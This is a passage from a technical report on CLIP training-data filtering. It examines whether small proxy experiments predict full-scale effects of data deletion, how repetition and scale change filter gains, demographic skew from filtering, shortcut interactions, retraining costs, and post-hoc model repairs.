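Gadre and colleagues tested many of the same filters at several of DataComp's scales and calculated the rank correlation between the results at each pair of scales.

| Measure | Small and medium | Small and large | Medium and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.895 | 0.811 | 0.847 |
| Average over 38 tasks | 0.854 | 0.708 | 0.876 |

These correlations are high, and Gadre and colleagues conclude that the smaller scales are a useful guide to the larger ones. But if the comparison included their random subsets of the pool, some of the agreement is weak evidence for this, because even a mediocre proxy can rank a random 1% of the pairs last.

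They give no correlation with the extra-large scale, but six of their training sets appear at all four scales. The table shows each set's ImageNet accuracy. The LAION-style filter keeps pairs that meet LAION-2B's similarity threshold and have an English caption.

| Training set | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 72.3% |
| LAION-style filter | 3.1% | 23.0% | 55.3% | 75.5% |
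| Top 20% by ViT-L/14 score | 4.2% | 26.0% | 57.0% | 76.1% |
| Top 30% by ViT-B/32 score | 4.5% | 28.5% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score and ImageNet-like content | 3.9% | 29.7% | 63.1% | 79.2% |

These six sets rank in the same order at the large scale as at the extra-large scale. The medium-scale ranking is also the same, except that it separates two filters that tie at the larger scales. The small-scale ranking is much less reliable, with a rank correlation of only 0.64 with the extra-large ranking. The main discrepancy is the combined filter in the last row, which produced DataComp-1B. It ranks fourth at the small scale but first at every other scale, so someone who could run only small-scale experiments would have rejected it.

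The combined filter probably does badly at the small scale because it leaves too few pairs. It keeps 1.4 million there and 1.4 billion at the extra-large scale. The model sees each pair about nine times in both cases, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

The results from random subsets support this explanation. Training on a random tenth of the pool, using each pair ten times, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 2.5% to 1.0% at the small scale, a relative loss of 60%. The loss was 39% at the medium scale and 7% at the large one. A small proxy therefore exaggerates the harm from deleting a large share of the data, and a targeted deletion of millions of pairs could look worse on the proxy than at full scale. Comparing the targeted deletion with a random deletion of the same number of pairs would correct for most of this exaggeration.

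One filter did far worse at the large scale than its medium-scale result suggested. It combined the ViT-L/14 score with similarity to ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet. At the medium scale it reached 29.0%, 1.7 points better than the ViT-L/14 score alone, but at the large scale it reached 50.6%, 7.2 points worse. An almost identical filter that used ViT-B/32 scores reached 60.5% at the large scale, so a faulty run seems more likely than a real effect of scale. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether a small-scale result was misleading or the full-scale run went wrong.

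### How much one filter helps at each scale

The size of the benefit can change considerably with scale, even when the ranking stays the same. Keeping the top 30% of pairs by ViT-L/14 score improved ImageNet accuracy at every scale, but the gain first grew and then shrank as scale increased.

| Scale | Gain over the full pool, in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.6 | 2.7% |
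| Medium | 9.7 | 11.8% |
| Large | 11.9 | 22.0% |
| Extra large | 4.1 | 14.8% |

The gain from filtering fell from 11.9 to 4.1 points partly because the baseline was more accurate. The model trained on the full pool got 54.1% of ImageNet wrong at the large scale but only 27.7% at the extra-large scale, so the filter had fewer errors to remove. If it had removed 22.0% of them, as it did at the large scale, the gain would have been 6.1 points. By this estimate, the more accurate baseline accounts for 5.8 points of the 7.8-point fall, or about three-quarters.

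Other ways of allowing for the baseline give different answers. In log-odds, the filter's gain was 0.48 at the large scale and 0.22 at the extra-large one. A gain of 0.48 at the extra-large scale would have raised accuracy by 8.5 points, so the baseline would account for less than half of the fall in the filter's gain. But some ImageNet photographs may be impossible for any model to classify correctly. If these made up 10% of the test, and the filter removed the same share of the remaining errors at both scales, the baseline would explain about nine-tenths of the fall.

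Another of Gadre and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the share of errors removed is a sensible measure. They trained models of three sizes on DataComp-1B and compared them with models of the same sizes trained for the same amount on OpenAI's data. DataComp-1B's lead on ImageNet shrank from 5.9 points with ViT-B/32 to 5.2 with ViT-B/16 and 3.7 with ViT-L/14. But the share of errors it removed hardly changed when only the model grew, at 16%, 16% and 15%.

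On that measure, the filter helped less at the extra-large scale, where the pool and the length of training had also grown tenfold. This may be because a long run on the full pool includes plenty of good pairs even without filtering. At the large scale, the filtered set contains 384 million pairs, each used about three times. The unfiltered extra-large run includes 3.8 billion pairs that would pass the same filter, each used once.

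A repair's effect could shrink in the same way. If deleting some pairs cut the error rate by 12 percentage points on a proxy and by 4 at full scale, it might still be removing a similar share of each model's errors. Reporting only the change in percentage points would make the repair look like it had mostly failed.

### Why repeated pairs lose value

DataComp fixes the amount of training at each scale. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) varied that amount for ViT-B/32 CLIP models trained on the medium pool of 128 million pairs, and found that the best filter depends on how long the model trains.

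One comparison used a LAION-style filter that keeps about a tenth of the pool. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. Beyond 450 million pairs, the model trained on unfiltered data was better. By then the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, while the other had seen each pair three or four times. A researcher who chose the filter based on the shorter run would have picked the worse dataset for a run longer than 450 million pairs.

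To predict where such reversals occur, Goyal and colleagues start with a common formula for how a model's error $y$ falls as it sees more pairs:

$$y=a\,n^{b}+d$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs seen, $d$ is the error that no amount of training would remove, and $a$ sets the scale. The exponent $b$ is negative and measures how useful the data are, with more negative values meaning more useful. They then assume that this usefulness shrinks each time the model sees the same pairs again:

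$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

The half-life $\tau$ is the number of repetitions after which the data are half as useful. Putting the two together gives the error after $k$ passes through a dataset:

$$y_k=d+a\,N^{b_1}\left(\frac{2}{1}\right)^{b_2}\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3}\cdots\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset. Each fraction is the factor by which one more pass increases the number of pairs seen, counting repeats.

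Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs by T-MARS score and estimated these values for each of the top four tenths of the pool. The best tenth had a $b$ of −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. After about four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on the first pass.

A half-life of four passes would produce that result. The best tenth's exponent would go from −0.18 on the first pass to −0.15, −0.13, −0.11 and −0.09 on the next four. Between the first pass and the fifth, the part of the error that training can remove would fall by 19%. The same number of new pairs of equal quality would lower it by 25%.

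For a mixture of several pools, the formula averages their exponents and multiplies the half-life by the number of pools. The half-life grows because CLIP compares each pair with the others in its batch, and in a larger dataset a repeated pair is compared with more new negatives. With this formula, Goyal and colleagues could predict results for mixtures from models trained on the separate tenths. For ImageNet, it predicted that the top 10% of pairs would work best for training runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% between 100 million and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. In actual training runs, the top 10% did best at 32 million and the top 30% at 640 million.

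This makes it risky to reuse a filter's threshold from a short run in a long one, but a larger pool should weaken the effect. Goyal and colleagues suggest that with ten times as many pairs, the LAION-style filter might keep its lead through many more repetitions. The results for random tenths of DataComp's pools are consistent with this, since the same tenfold repetition did much less damage at the larger scales. The formula also predicted the errors of existing CLIP models trained on as many as 34 billion pairs, counting repeats. It remains unclear whether the values for each quality level would stay the same in a pool 100 times larger, and a researcher would need to know this to set a full-scale threshold from a small experiment.

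Repetition also matters for targeted removal, because deleting pairs without shortening the training means showing the rest more often. In Cao and colleagues' experiment with text in images, training on all 1.1 billion original pairs showed each one about 10 times, while training on the remaining 0.7 billion showed each one about 16 times. Their random deletion left the same number of pairs, so the comparison between targeted and random deletion was fair.

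The declining value of repetition is a bigger problem for the idea of keeping every camel pair and showing the 500 without sand 19 times as often. The later repetitions would probably teach the model much less than the early ones, so showing camels with and without sand equally often might not cancel the association. The size of the drop is uncertain because the half-lives describe pools of millions of pairs, not a few hundred rare ones.

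### Comparing datasets along a curve

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, object that DataComp compares datasets at only a few scales, which leaves it unclear whether a lead will last. They trained models of 15 sizes for 11 different lengths of time, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion pairs, and adjusted settings such as the learning rate for each run. They then fitted a curve to the lowest error at each amount of computation $C$:

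$$\mathcal{L}(C)=A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

$E$ is the error that remains however much computation the model gets, $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the error falls, and $B$ accounts for models so small that they are barely better than guessing. If two datasets' curves cross, the dataset that gives lower error at a small scale will give higher error at a large one.

One study compared three public datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each, using CLIP and a related model called MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. DataComp gave better ImageNet results than Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-2B, and its advantage grew with scale. On MS COCO retrieval, the two were about equal, with Re-LAION slightly ahead. The third dataset, DFN, did best on both tests, but its runs stopped at about 300 million pairs. DFN's creators had filtered it with a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS COCO,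 which gave DFN an advantage on these tests.

CLIP did better than MaMMUT on ImageNet when both were trained with little computation, but MaMMUT overtook it somewhere between $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations), or about 0.5% to 5% of the computation in an extra-large DataComp run. DataComp's small and medium scales are well below that range, so a researcher working at them would have picked the model that does worse at larger scales. Although this comparison was between models rather than datasets, it shows that a consistent lead across several small scales may not last.

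The crossing point also depended on the task. On a test that involves outlining objects, given after some extra training, MaMMUT overtook CLIP at only about $10^9$ GFLOPs. A proxy large enough to predict ImageNet accuracy may therefore be too small, or larger than necessary, to predict other results, such as how often CLIP mistakes a camel for a horse.

Nezhurina and colleagues also used their curves to predict ImageNet accuracy for much longer runs on 12.8 billion pairs. For CLIP, they predicted 79.6% (95% confidence interval 78.8% to 80.4%), and the model that Gadre's team had trained reached 79.2%. For MaMMUT, they predicted 82.0% (81.5% to 82.6%), but their own model reached only 80.3%. They attribute the shortfall to repetition, because the long run used each pair about nine times and the curves came from runs with little repetition. If so, a scaling curve that is accurate for fresh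 data can overestimate the accuracy of a model that has to reuse its pairs, as a model trained after a large deletion does.

### Do small and large models learn from the same examples?

Rankings compare whole datasets, but attribution requires small and large models to agree about individual examples. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, looked for such agreement in language models and image classifiers, but not in CLIP.

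Their largest language model had 760 million parameters, or adjustable weights. They trained it and several smaller models on ten collections of text, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data-selection methods. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the collections that gave the small models a low loss did the same for the large one. The agreement was generally close even for models with 57 million parameters, which took 1/175 as much computation to train. For models trained with 1/370 as much computation, the agreement was noticeably weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, but stayed strong on the other four.

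Small and large models can agree on a test's average without agreeing on each item. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the losses of the 57-million-parameter models and the largest model moved together for the great majority of items, but on SQuAD they did so for fewer. A repair is meant to fix errors on particular images, such as camels on grass, so this variation between items matters more than a high average correlation.

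Some of the small models were useful proxies even when their answers on HellaSwag were no better than guesses, because their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. The same may apply to CLIP's misreading. DataComp's medium-scale models were rarely misled by sticky notes, yet the unfiltered one already had a text-matching score of 0.268. Comparing similarities might therefore have revealed a developing problem that counting wrong labels would have missed.

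Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK scores from image classifiers of different widths and tested how well the scores predicted the widest network's outputs after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the LDS was about 0.21 at best and fell only to 0.19 for networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest.

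So using a small network reduces accuracy only slightly, but the scores aren't very accurate to begin with. An LDS of 0.21 means they predict only a small part of how the outputs vary between retrained models. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current scoring methods and the randomness of training, and they warn that better scores might depend more on the size of the model. For now, the quality of the scores seems to be a bigger obstacle than the size of the proxy.

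They also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to a repair. They picked four CIFAR-10 test images at random and trained two sizes of network, one with about 64 times as many weights as the other, after many different deletions. Some deletions removed examples with very high or very low TRAK scores, some removed those most or least similar to the test image, and others were random. For each image, they averaged the margin by which eight networks of each size favoured the right class. Across the deletions, the large networks' margins increased linearly with the small networks' margins, so a deletion that helped one size generally helped the other.

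This is encouraging because it tests the effect of deletion on single images and includes the removal of harmful examples. But it covers only four images, and the researchers did not specifically pick images the networks got wrong. Both networks also learned from the same 50,000 pictures, so only model size changed.

Selecting examples from a large pool required a larger proxy than comparing ten whole collections did, and it more closely resembles targeted removal. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to select training text for the largest model. The selected text beat random text at every proxy size, but the advantage began to shrink when the proxy's training computation fell to about a quarter of the large model's. The experiment covered only two tasks, so that fraction may not apply elsewhere.

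### Following one repair to full scale

A limited search found no count of how often a targeted repair that worked on a proxy CLIP model also worked at full scale, so this report can't give a success rate. DataComp's rank correlations don't provide one, because they measure whether filters keep their order on broad tests, and a filter can keep its rank while its effect on a shortcut changes. For instance, the CLIP-score filter improved ImageNet accuracy at both the medium and large scales, but increased misreading only at the large scale.

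Cao and colleagues' experiment with text in images comes closest to following a repair from small scale to full scale. Removing the images with text eliminated 51% of the errors on photographs containing a misleading word when the encoder was ViT-B/16, and 57% when it was the larger ViT-L/14. The repair therefore held with a larger image encoder, but the researchers did not test the deletion on a small pool and then repeat it on a larger one. Lin and colleagues' runs range from 3 million to 107 million pairs, but the filters were different.

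A fix for a localized error is especially hard to carry over to a larger pool. If 230 pairs in DataComp's extra-large pool caused a mistake, the small pool would contain none of them about 79% of the time, because it is a random thousandth of the extra-large one. The proxy would then either not make the mistake or make it for another reason. A diffuse error doesn't have this problem because random sampling preserves the proportions, so 95% of the camel pairs would still show sand.

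That difference could help identify the cause. If models trained on several small random pools all make an error, a few unusual pairs can't be responsible for it. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because a small model may be too weak to learn the shortcut.

Even when the proxy makes the mistake, a list of pairs to delete covers only the pool it came from. If attribution finds 400 harmful pairs in the medium pool, the large pool probably contains about 4,000 of the same kind, and the list includes only a tenth of them. To delete the rest, the researcher has to turn the list into a rule, such as a search for certain captions or near-duplicates, or a model like FLYT's that can score new pairs. The rule could miss harmful pairs or remove useful ones, so the researcher also has to test it at the larger scale.

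DataComp's nested pools would suit such a test. A researcher could develop a rule for deleting training pairs on the medium pool and apply it unchanged to the large one. At each scale, they could train one model after the targeted deletion and another after a random deletion of the same size. Recording the difference between the similarity scores for "camel" and "horse", as well as the number of wrong labels, could reveal whether the deletion had the same effect in a model too weak to show the error clearly.

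## What removal costs

Deleting training pairs can repair an error at full scale and still not be worth doing. CLIP also learned other things from the deleted pairs, and a model trained without them may be worse at recognising some of the people and places they show. Repairing one shortcut can expose another. Testing a deletion properly also takes many training runs. Methods that correct an already trained model avoid some of these problems.

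### Losses that an average hides

Removing images with text from BLIP's training data took 24.5 points off its TextCaps score. If one of DataComp's 38 tasks fell by that much while each of the others rose by one point, the average would still rise by 0.3 points, and the deletion would look like a success judged by the average alone. Gadre and colleagues' results include a milder case. Keeping only the tenth of the large pool with the highest CLIP scores raised both ImageNet accuracy and the 38-task average but lowered the retrieval score from 0.419 to 0.413.

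It is easy to calculate the cost for each task separately. For task $t$, it is

$$c_t=\bar A_t(S\setminus R)-\bar A_t(S\setminus D)$$

where $\bar A_t$ is the accuracy on that task averaged over several training runs. As before, $S$ is the full training set, $D$ the deleted pairs and $R$ a random set of the same size. A positive $c_t$ means that deleting these particular pairs did more harm than deleting as many at random.

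Accuracy on a single task is noisier than the average across tasks. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the standard error of $c_t$ is $\sqrt{2/n}$ points with $n$ runs per dataset, or 0.8 for three runs and 0.45 for ten. With 38 tasks, about two would show a significant change at the 5% level even if the deletion had no effect. Researchers can reduce these false positives by naming the tasks most at risk before they retrain.

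Counting words in the captions could help developers choose what to test after a deletion. For each word $w$, they would calculate $|D_w|/|S_w|$, the share of its pairs that the deletion removes. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,000 deleted camel pairs have captions containing the word "Bedouin", and the whole corpus has only 2,000 such pairs. CLIP would lose 75% of its examples for that word, so it would be worth testing on pictures of Bedouin life. The calculation needs no training run, but it can't predict how much accuracy the model will lose. A common word may still have plenty of pairs after losing a large share of them.

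A limited search found no study that lists losses by task or by concept after a targeted deletion from CLIP's training data.

### Whose pictures a filter removes

There is better evidence on which pairs filtering removes. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the CLIP-score filter on DataComp's small pool. They kept the top 30% of the 12.8 million pairs by ViT-L/14 score and compared pass rates, the share of each kind of pair that survived. The pool has no information about the people in it, so they inferred it from caption words, faces and websites.

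Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images. It labelled 42.1% more of these images male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for images labelled male. These figures imply pass rates of about 29% and 25%, so images labelled female were roughly 13% less likely to pass the filter.

Hong and colleagues checked this by comparing the faces with photographs of people who had reported their own gender and race. The pass rates were then 28% for men and 25% for women. This gap is only a little more than twice its standard error, but it is in the same direction.

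The pattern also varied with age. Among the young, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often, while above the age of 20 the reverse was true. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of the groups that were already scarce. Their results for race fit this description less well. Faces that the second method classed as White made up 66.8% of the sample but passed less often than those it classed as Latino or Black. Faces classed as Asian passed least often.

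Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample from the pool and passed 48% of the time. If the sample's overall pass rate was 30%, English captions rose to about 57% of the filtered data, and captions in other languages passed only about 20% of the time. This gap is unsurprising because OpenAI trained the filtering model on English captions, but the filter removes the images along with the captions. Websites with non-Western country domains also lost a larger share of their pairs than Western ones.

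The filter was also more likely to keep captions that matched some gender stereotypes. Captions with words like "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they also mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men. Filtering this way could strengthen the link between gender and occupation that data balancing is meant to weaken.

Hong and colleagues caution that these gaps don't prove that the filter responds to the groups themselves. Some groups may appear more often on websites with better image descriptions. The audit covers the data, not the models trained on them, so it is still a guess that such a model would do worse on photographs of older women. Retraining would show whether it does, if a random set of the same size served as the control.

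A targeted deletion is usually much smaller than a filter that discards 70% of the pool, so it should change the overall mix of people in the data much less. It could still remove a large share of the pictures of a few groups. Many photographs of camels on sand presumably come from North Africa and the Middle East, so deleting them would also remove pictures of people who live and work there. The same audit would work on any deletion list and would take little effort.

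### When one shortcut hides another

Removing one misleading cue can make a model do worse because of another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared influence scores) documented it in 2023 using UrbanCars, a test in which both the background and an accompanying object can mislead the model.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear classifier. Each cue has a salience, $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of training examples in which the cue agrees with the correct label. The classifier is right when the saliences of the cues that point to the correct class add up to more than those of the cues that point to the wrong one.

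Suppose a classifier tells camels from horses by the animal's shape, sand, and a colourful blanket on the animal's back. The cues agree with the label in about 90%, 95% and 80% of the training images, which gives saliences of 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. The table shows the totals for four kinds of camel photograph.

| Camel photograph | All cues in use | Blanket shortcut removed | Sand shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
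| Sand, blanket | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Sand, no blanket | 3.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Grass, blanket | 0.7 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Grass, no blanket | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

With all cues in use, the classifier gets only camels on grass without a blanket wrong. Removing the blanket shortcut makes it also mistake camels on grass with a blanket for horses. It relies on sand exactly as much as before, but the blanket no longer makes up for the missing sand. If the sand shortcut is removed instead, the classifier gets all four groups right, even though it still has the blanket shortcut.

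Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although accuracy can fall for particular groups. It is most efficient to remove the most salient shortcut first and stop once the animal's shape outweighs everything that remains. In 19,200 simulated cases, the theory correctly predicted whether a group's accuracy would rise or fall 99.4% of the time. But in those simulations, the training images contained no information from the removed cue. Randomising the cue in only half of the images produced just 35% of the predicted new errors. Deleting pairs often weakens a cue without eliminating it, so it may cause fewer of these errors than the theory predicts.

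None of this evidence comes from repairing CLIP. Alavi tested the theory on linear models and ordinary image classifiers, and used CLIP only to score concepts. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that models can start relying on unknown shortcuts when researchers remove the known ones. It adds that it remains unclear how to deal with shortcuts when a model is pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned. *MiMu* (2025), which studies transformers with several shortcuts, suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the effects of such interactions to future work.

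The closest evidence on CLIP is that the CLIP-score filter raised ImageNet accuracy but more than doubled the errors on photographs with misleading notes. That filter wasn't aimed at a shortcut, so the result doesn't show one shortcut replacing another. A better test would take the model that Cao and colleagues trained on images without text and measure how much it relies on backgrounds. It may rely on them more than a model trained on images with text, since it can't match pictures with captions by reading.

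### The price of a retraining test

Testing for these harms requires training several models for each deletion. Kang and colleagues say one run at DataComp's small scale takes about two hours of training and two hours of evaluation on an H100, a faster graphics processor than the A100.

A reasonable experiment might compare targeted deletion, random deletion, and deletion of the images that look most like the failing ones. With five deletion sizes and ten seeds for each combination, that makes 150 runs, or about 600 H100-hours. A machine with eight H100s would finish in just over three days. Ten more runs on the full pool would add 40 H100-hours.

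The experiment takes much more computing time at larger scales. Each total in the table is the two hours of training multiplied by the relative computation that Gadre and colleagues give for that scale, plus two hours for every evaluation. Larger encoders take longer to evaluate, but this makes little difference to the totals.

| Scale | Training hours per run | H100-hours for 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
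| Small | 2 | 600 |
| Medium | 20 | 3,300 |
| Large | 540 | 81,000 |
| Extra large | 23,200 | 3.5 million |

Small-scale experiments are practical to run, but their models are too weak to show most shortcuts. The smallest useful scale is probably medium for a shortcut like sand and large for misreading. At the large scale, testing one deletion size with two rules and three seeds would take six runs and about 3,250 hours. That is roughly the same time as the full experiment at medium scale, but the six runs could miss small effects.

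Evaluation takes half of the time at the small scale. Testing only the target error would save most of that evaluation time, but it would not show whether the model had lost other abilities. For attribution, training 100 models to compute TRAK scores, as Park and colleagues did for MS COCO, would take about 200 more H100-hours at the small scale if each model needed a full run. The same models could then score pairs for any number of errors.

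Dead links may make it impossible to repeat an old experiment. Kang and colleagues could download only 8.77 million of the small pool's 12.8 million pairs.

### Repairs that leave the training data alone

Correcting a finished model takes much less compute than retraining it. Several methods have done this on Waterbirds, one of the tasks on which D3M repaired ordinary classifiers.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, change the model's attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that gather information from different patches of an image. CLIP's image vector is largely a sum of what the heads contribute, so it is possible to calculate how far each one favours the right class:

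$$v_h=\langle z_h,t_{\text{right}}\rangle-\langle z_h,t_{\text{wrong}}\rangle$$

Here $z_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ and the two $t$ vectors come from the class descriptions. Yeo and colleagues take images of birds on mismatched backgrounds and compare those CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Heads that matter more in the failures probably carry the misleading association. The method replaces each of those heads' outputs with its average over the dataset, so the output no longer varies with the image. It also strengthens the heads that respond to the bird, using a language model's descriptions of how the classes differ.

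In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) edit the finished image vectors. They break the vectors down into 50 directions, rotated so that each image depends strongly on only a few. They then use text descriptions to find the directions that represent backgrounds, and rebuild the vectors without them.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, freeze both encoders and further train only the final layers that map images and text into the shared space. Extra terms in the loss separate the classes from each other and from the misleading cue. A person has to decide which cues are misleading, because some, such as yellow for a taxi, are reasonable clues.

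| Repair | CLIP model | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting attention heads | ViT-B/16 | 49.7% → 73.3% | 72.1% → 74.6% |
| Correcting attention heads | ViT-L/14 | 44.5% → 74.6% | 72.3% → 84.1% |
| Correcting attention heads | ViT-H/14 | 50.3% → 71.3% | 69.5% → 74.9% |
| Removing background concepts | ViT-B/32 | 38.1% → 60.7% | 84.8% → 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 44.9% → 77.5% | 90.8% → 84.7% |
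| Fine-tuning | ViT-L/14, larger images | 34.0% → 89.7% | 88.5% → 97.1% |

The averages are comparable only within a row, because Yang and colleagues weight each group by its size in the Waterbirds training set. All six worst-group gains exceed 20 points, and the average fell only for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues' gain is 22.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 59%, though they write it as 22.6%. When they rebuilt the vectors from all 50 directions, worst-group accuracy was only 39.0%, so almost all of the gain came from removing the background concepts.

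The fine-tuning result is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, without the extra terms, reached 77.1% and 89.7%. The extra terms mainly changed which part of the picture the model appeared to use. Before fine-tuning, the larger model recognised only 55.6% of waterbirds on water and 34.0% on land. The background explains the difference between those figures, but the model was also biased against answering "waterbird" on either background. Correcting that bias raises worst-group accuracy without making the model less dependent on the background.

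Gains on Waterbirds may not carry over to natural photographs, since its images are made by cutting out birds and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues corrected the heads they had found with Waterbirds, then tested CLIP on CounterAnimal's photographs of animals against less common backgrounds. Accuracy rose by only 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points for the three models. These gains are small, even allowing that most of the accuracy gap between CounterAnimal's common and less common backgrounds probably has other causes.

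The other results vary just as much. On CelebA, removing concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but the gap between the average and the worst group grew from 7.0 to 7.5 points. There may have been little to repair, because both Yang's and Yeo's teams found that CLIP hardly shows the link between gender and hair colour that misleads ordinary classifiers on this dataset. Correcting heads helped much more with occupations, cutting the accuracy gap between men and women from 74.0 to 10.0 points for the ten occupations where ViT-B/16 was most biased. Choosing the most biased occupations exaggerates the starting figure, but the average gap over all occupations also fell, from 16.3 to 9.4 points.

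Correcting a model may also preserve abilities that deletion would destroy. In the Waterbirds experiments, Yeo and colleagues found some heads that seemed to link birds with backgrounds and others that recognised the backgrounds. Switching off the first kind did much less damage to CLIP's ability to name the background. For gender, however, the same heads did both, so removing the bias also removed information about gender.

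### One model or every later model

One argument for cleaning the data instead is that each of these methods fixes one model, often for only one task, while a cleaned dataset benefits every model trained on it later. The results partly support this. Every new model has different heads, so someone has to find the faulty ones again. A repair that works on one model can also harm another. When Yeo and colleagues tested Ortho-Cali, an earlier method that adjusts the text vectors, it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 73.3% on ViT-L/14 but lowered it from 50.3% to 18.1% on ViT-H/14.

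Cleaning the data is also cheap for anyone about to train a new model, because they have to pay for the training anyway. The owner of a finished model would have to pay for the whole training run again. Yang and colleagues add that many shortcuts matter only in a particular field, and that people who pretrain a general model can't foresee them all. A hospital that finds a shortcut in its own scans would do better to correct its own copy of the model.

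Models trained on a cleaned dataset inherit its gaps as well as its repairs. Hong and colleagues point out that developers have used CLIP-filtered datasets to train image generators with tens of millions of users, so whatever a filter leaves out is missing from those systems. If a dataset's builders deleted every image containing text, no model could learn to read from it.

They could avoid this by publishing a list of the pairs and leaving the pairs in the dataset. A developer who needs a model to recognise products despite their labels could leave out the images with text, and one who needs it to read street signs could keep them.
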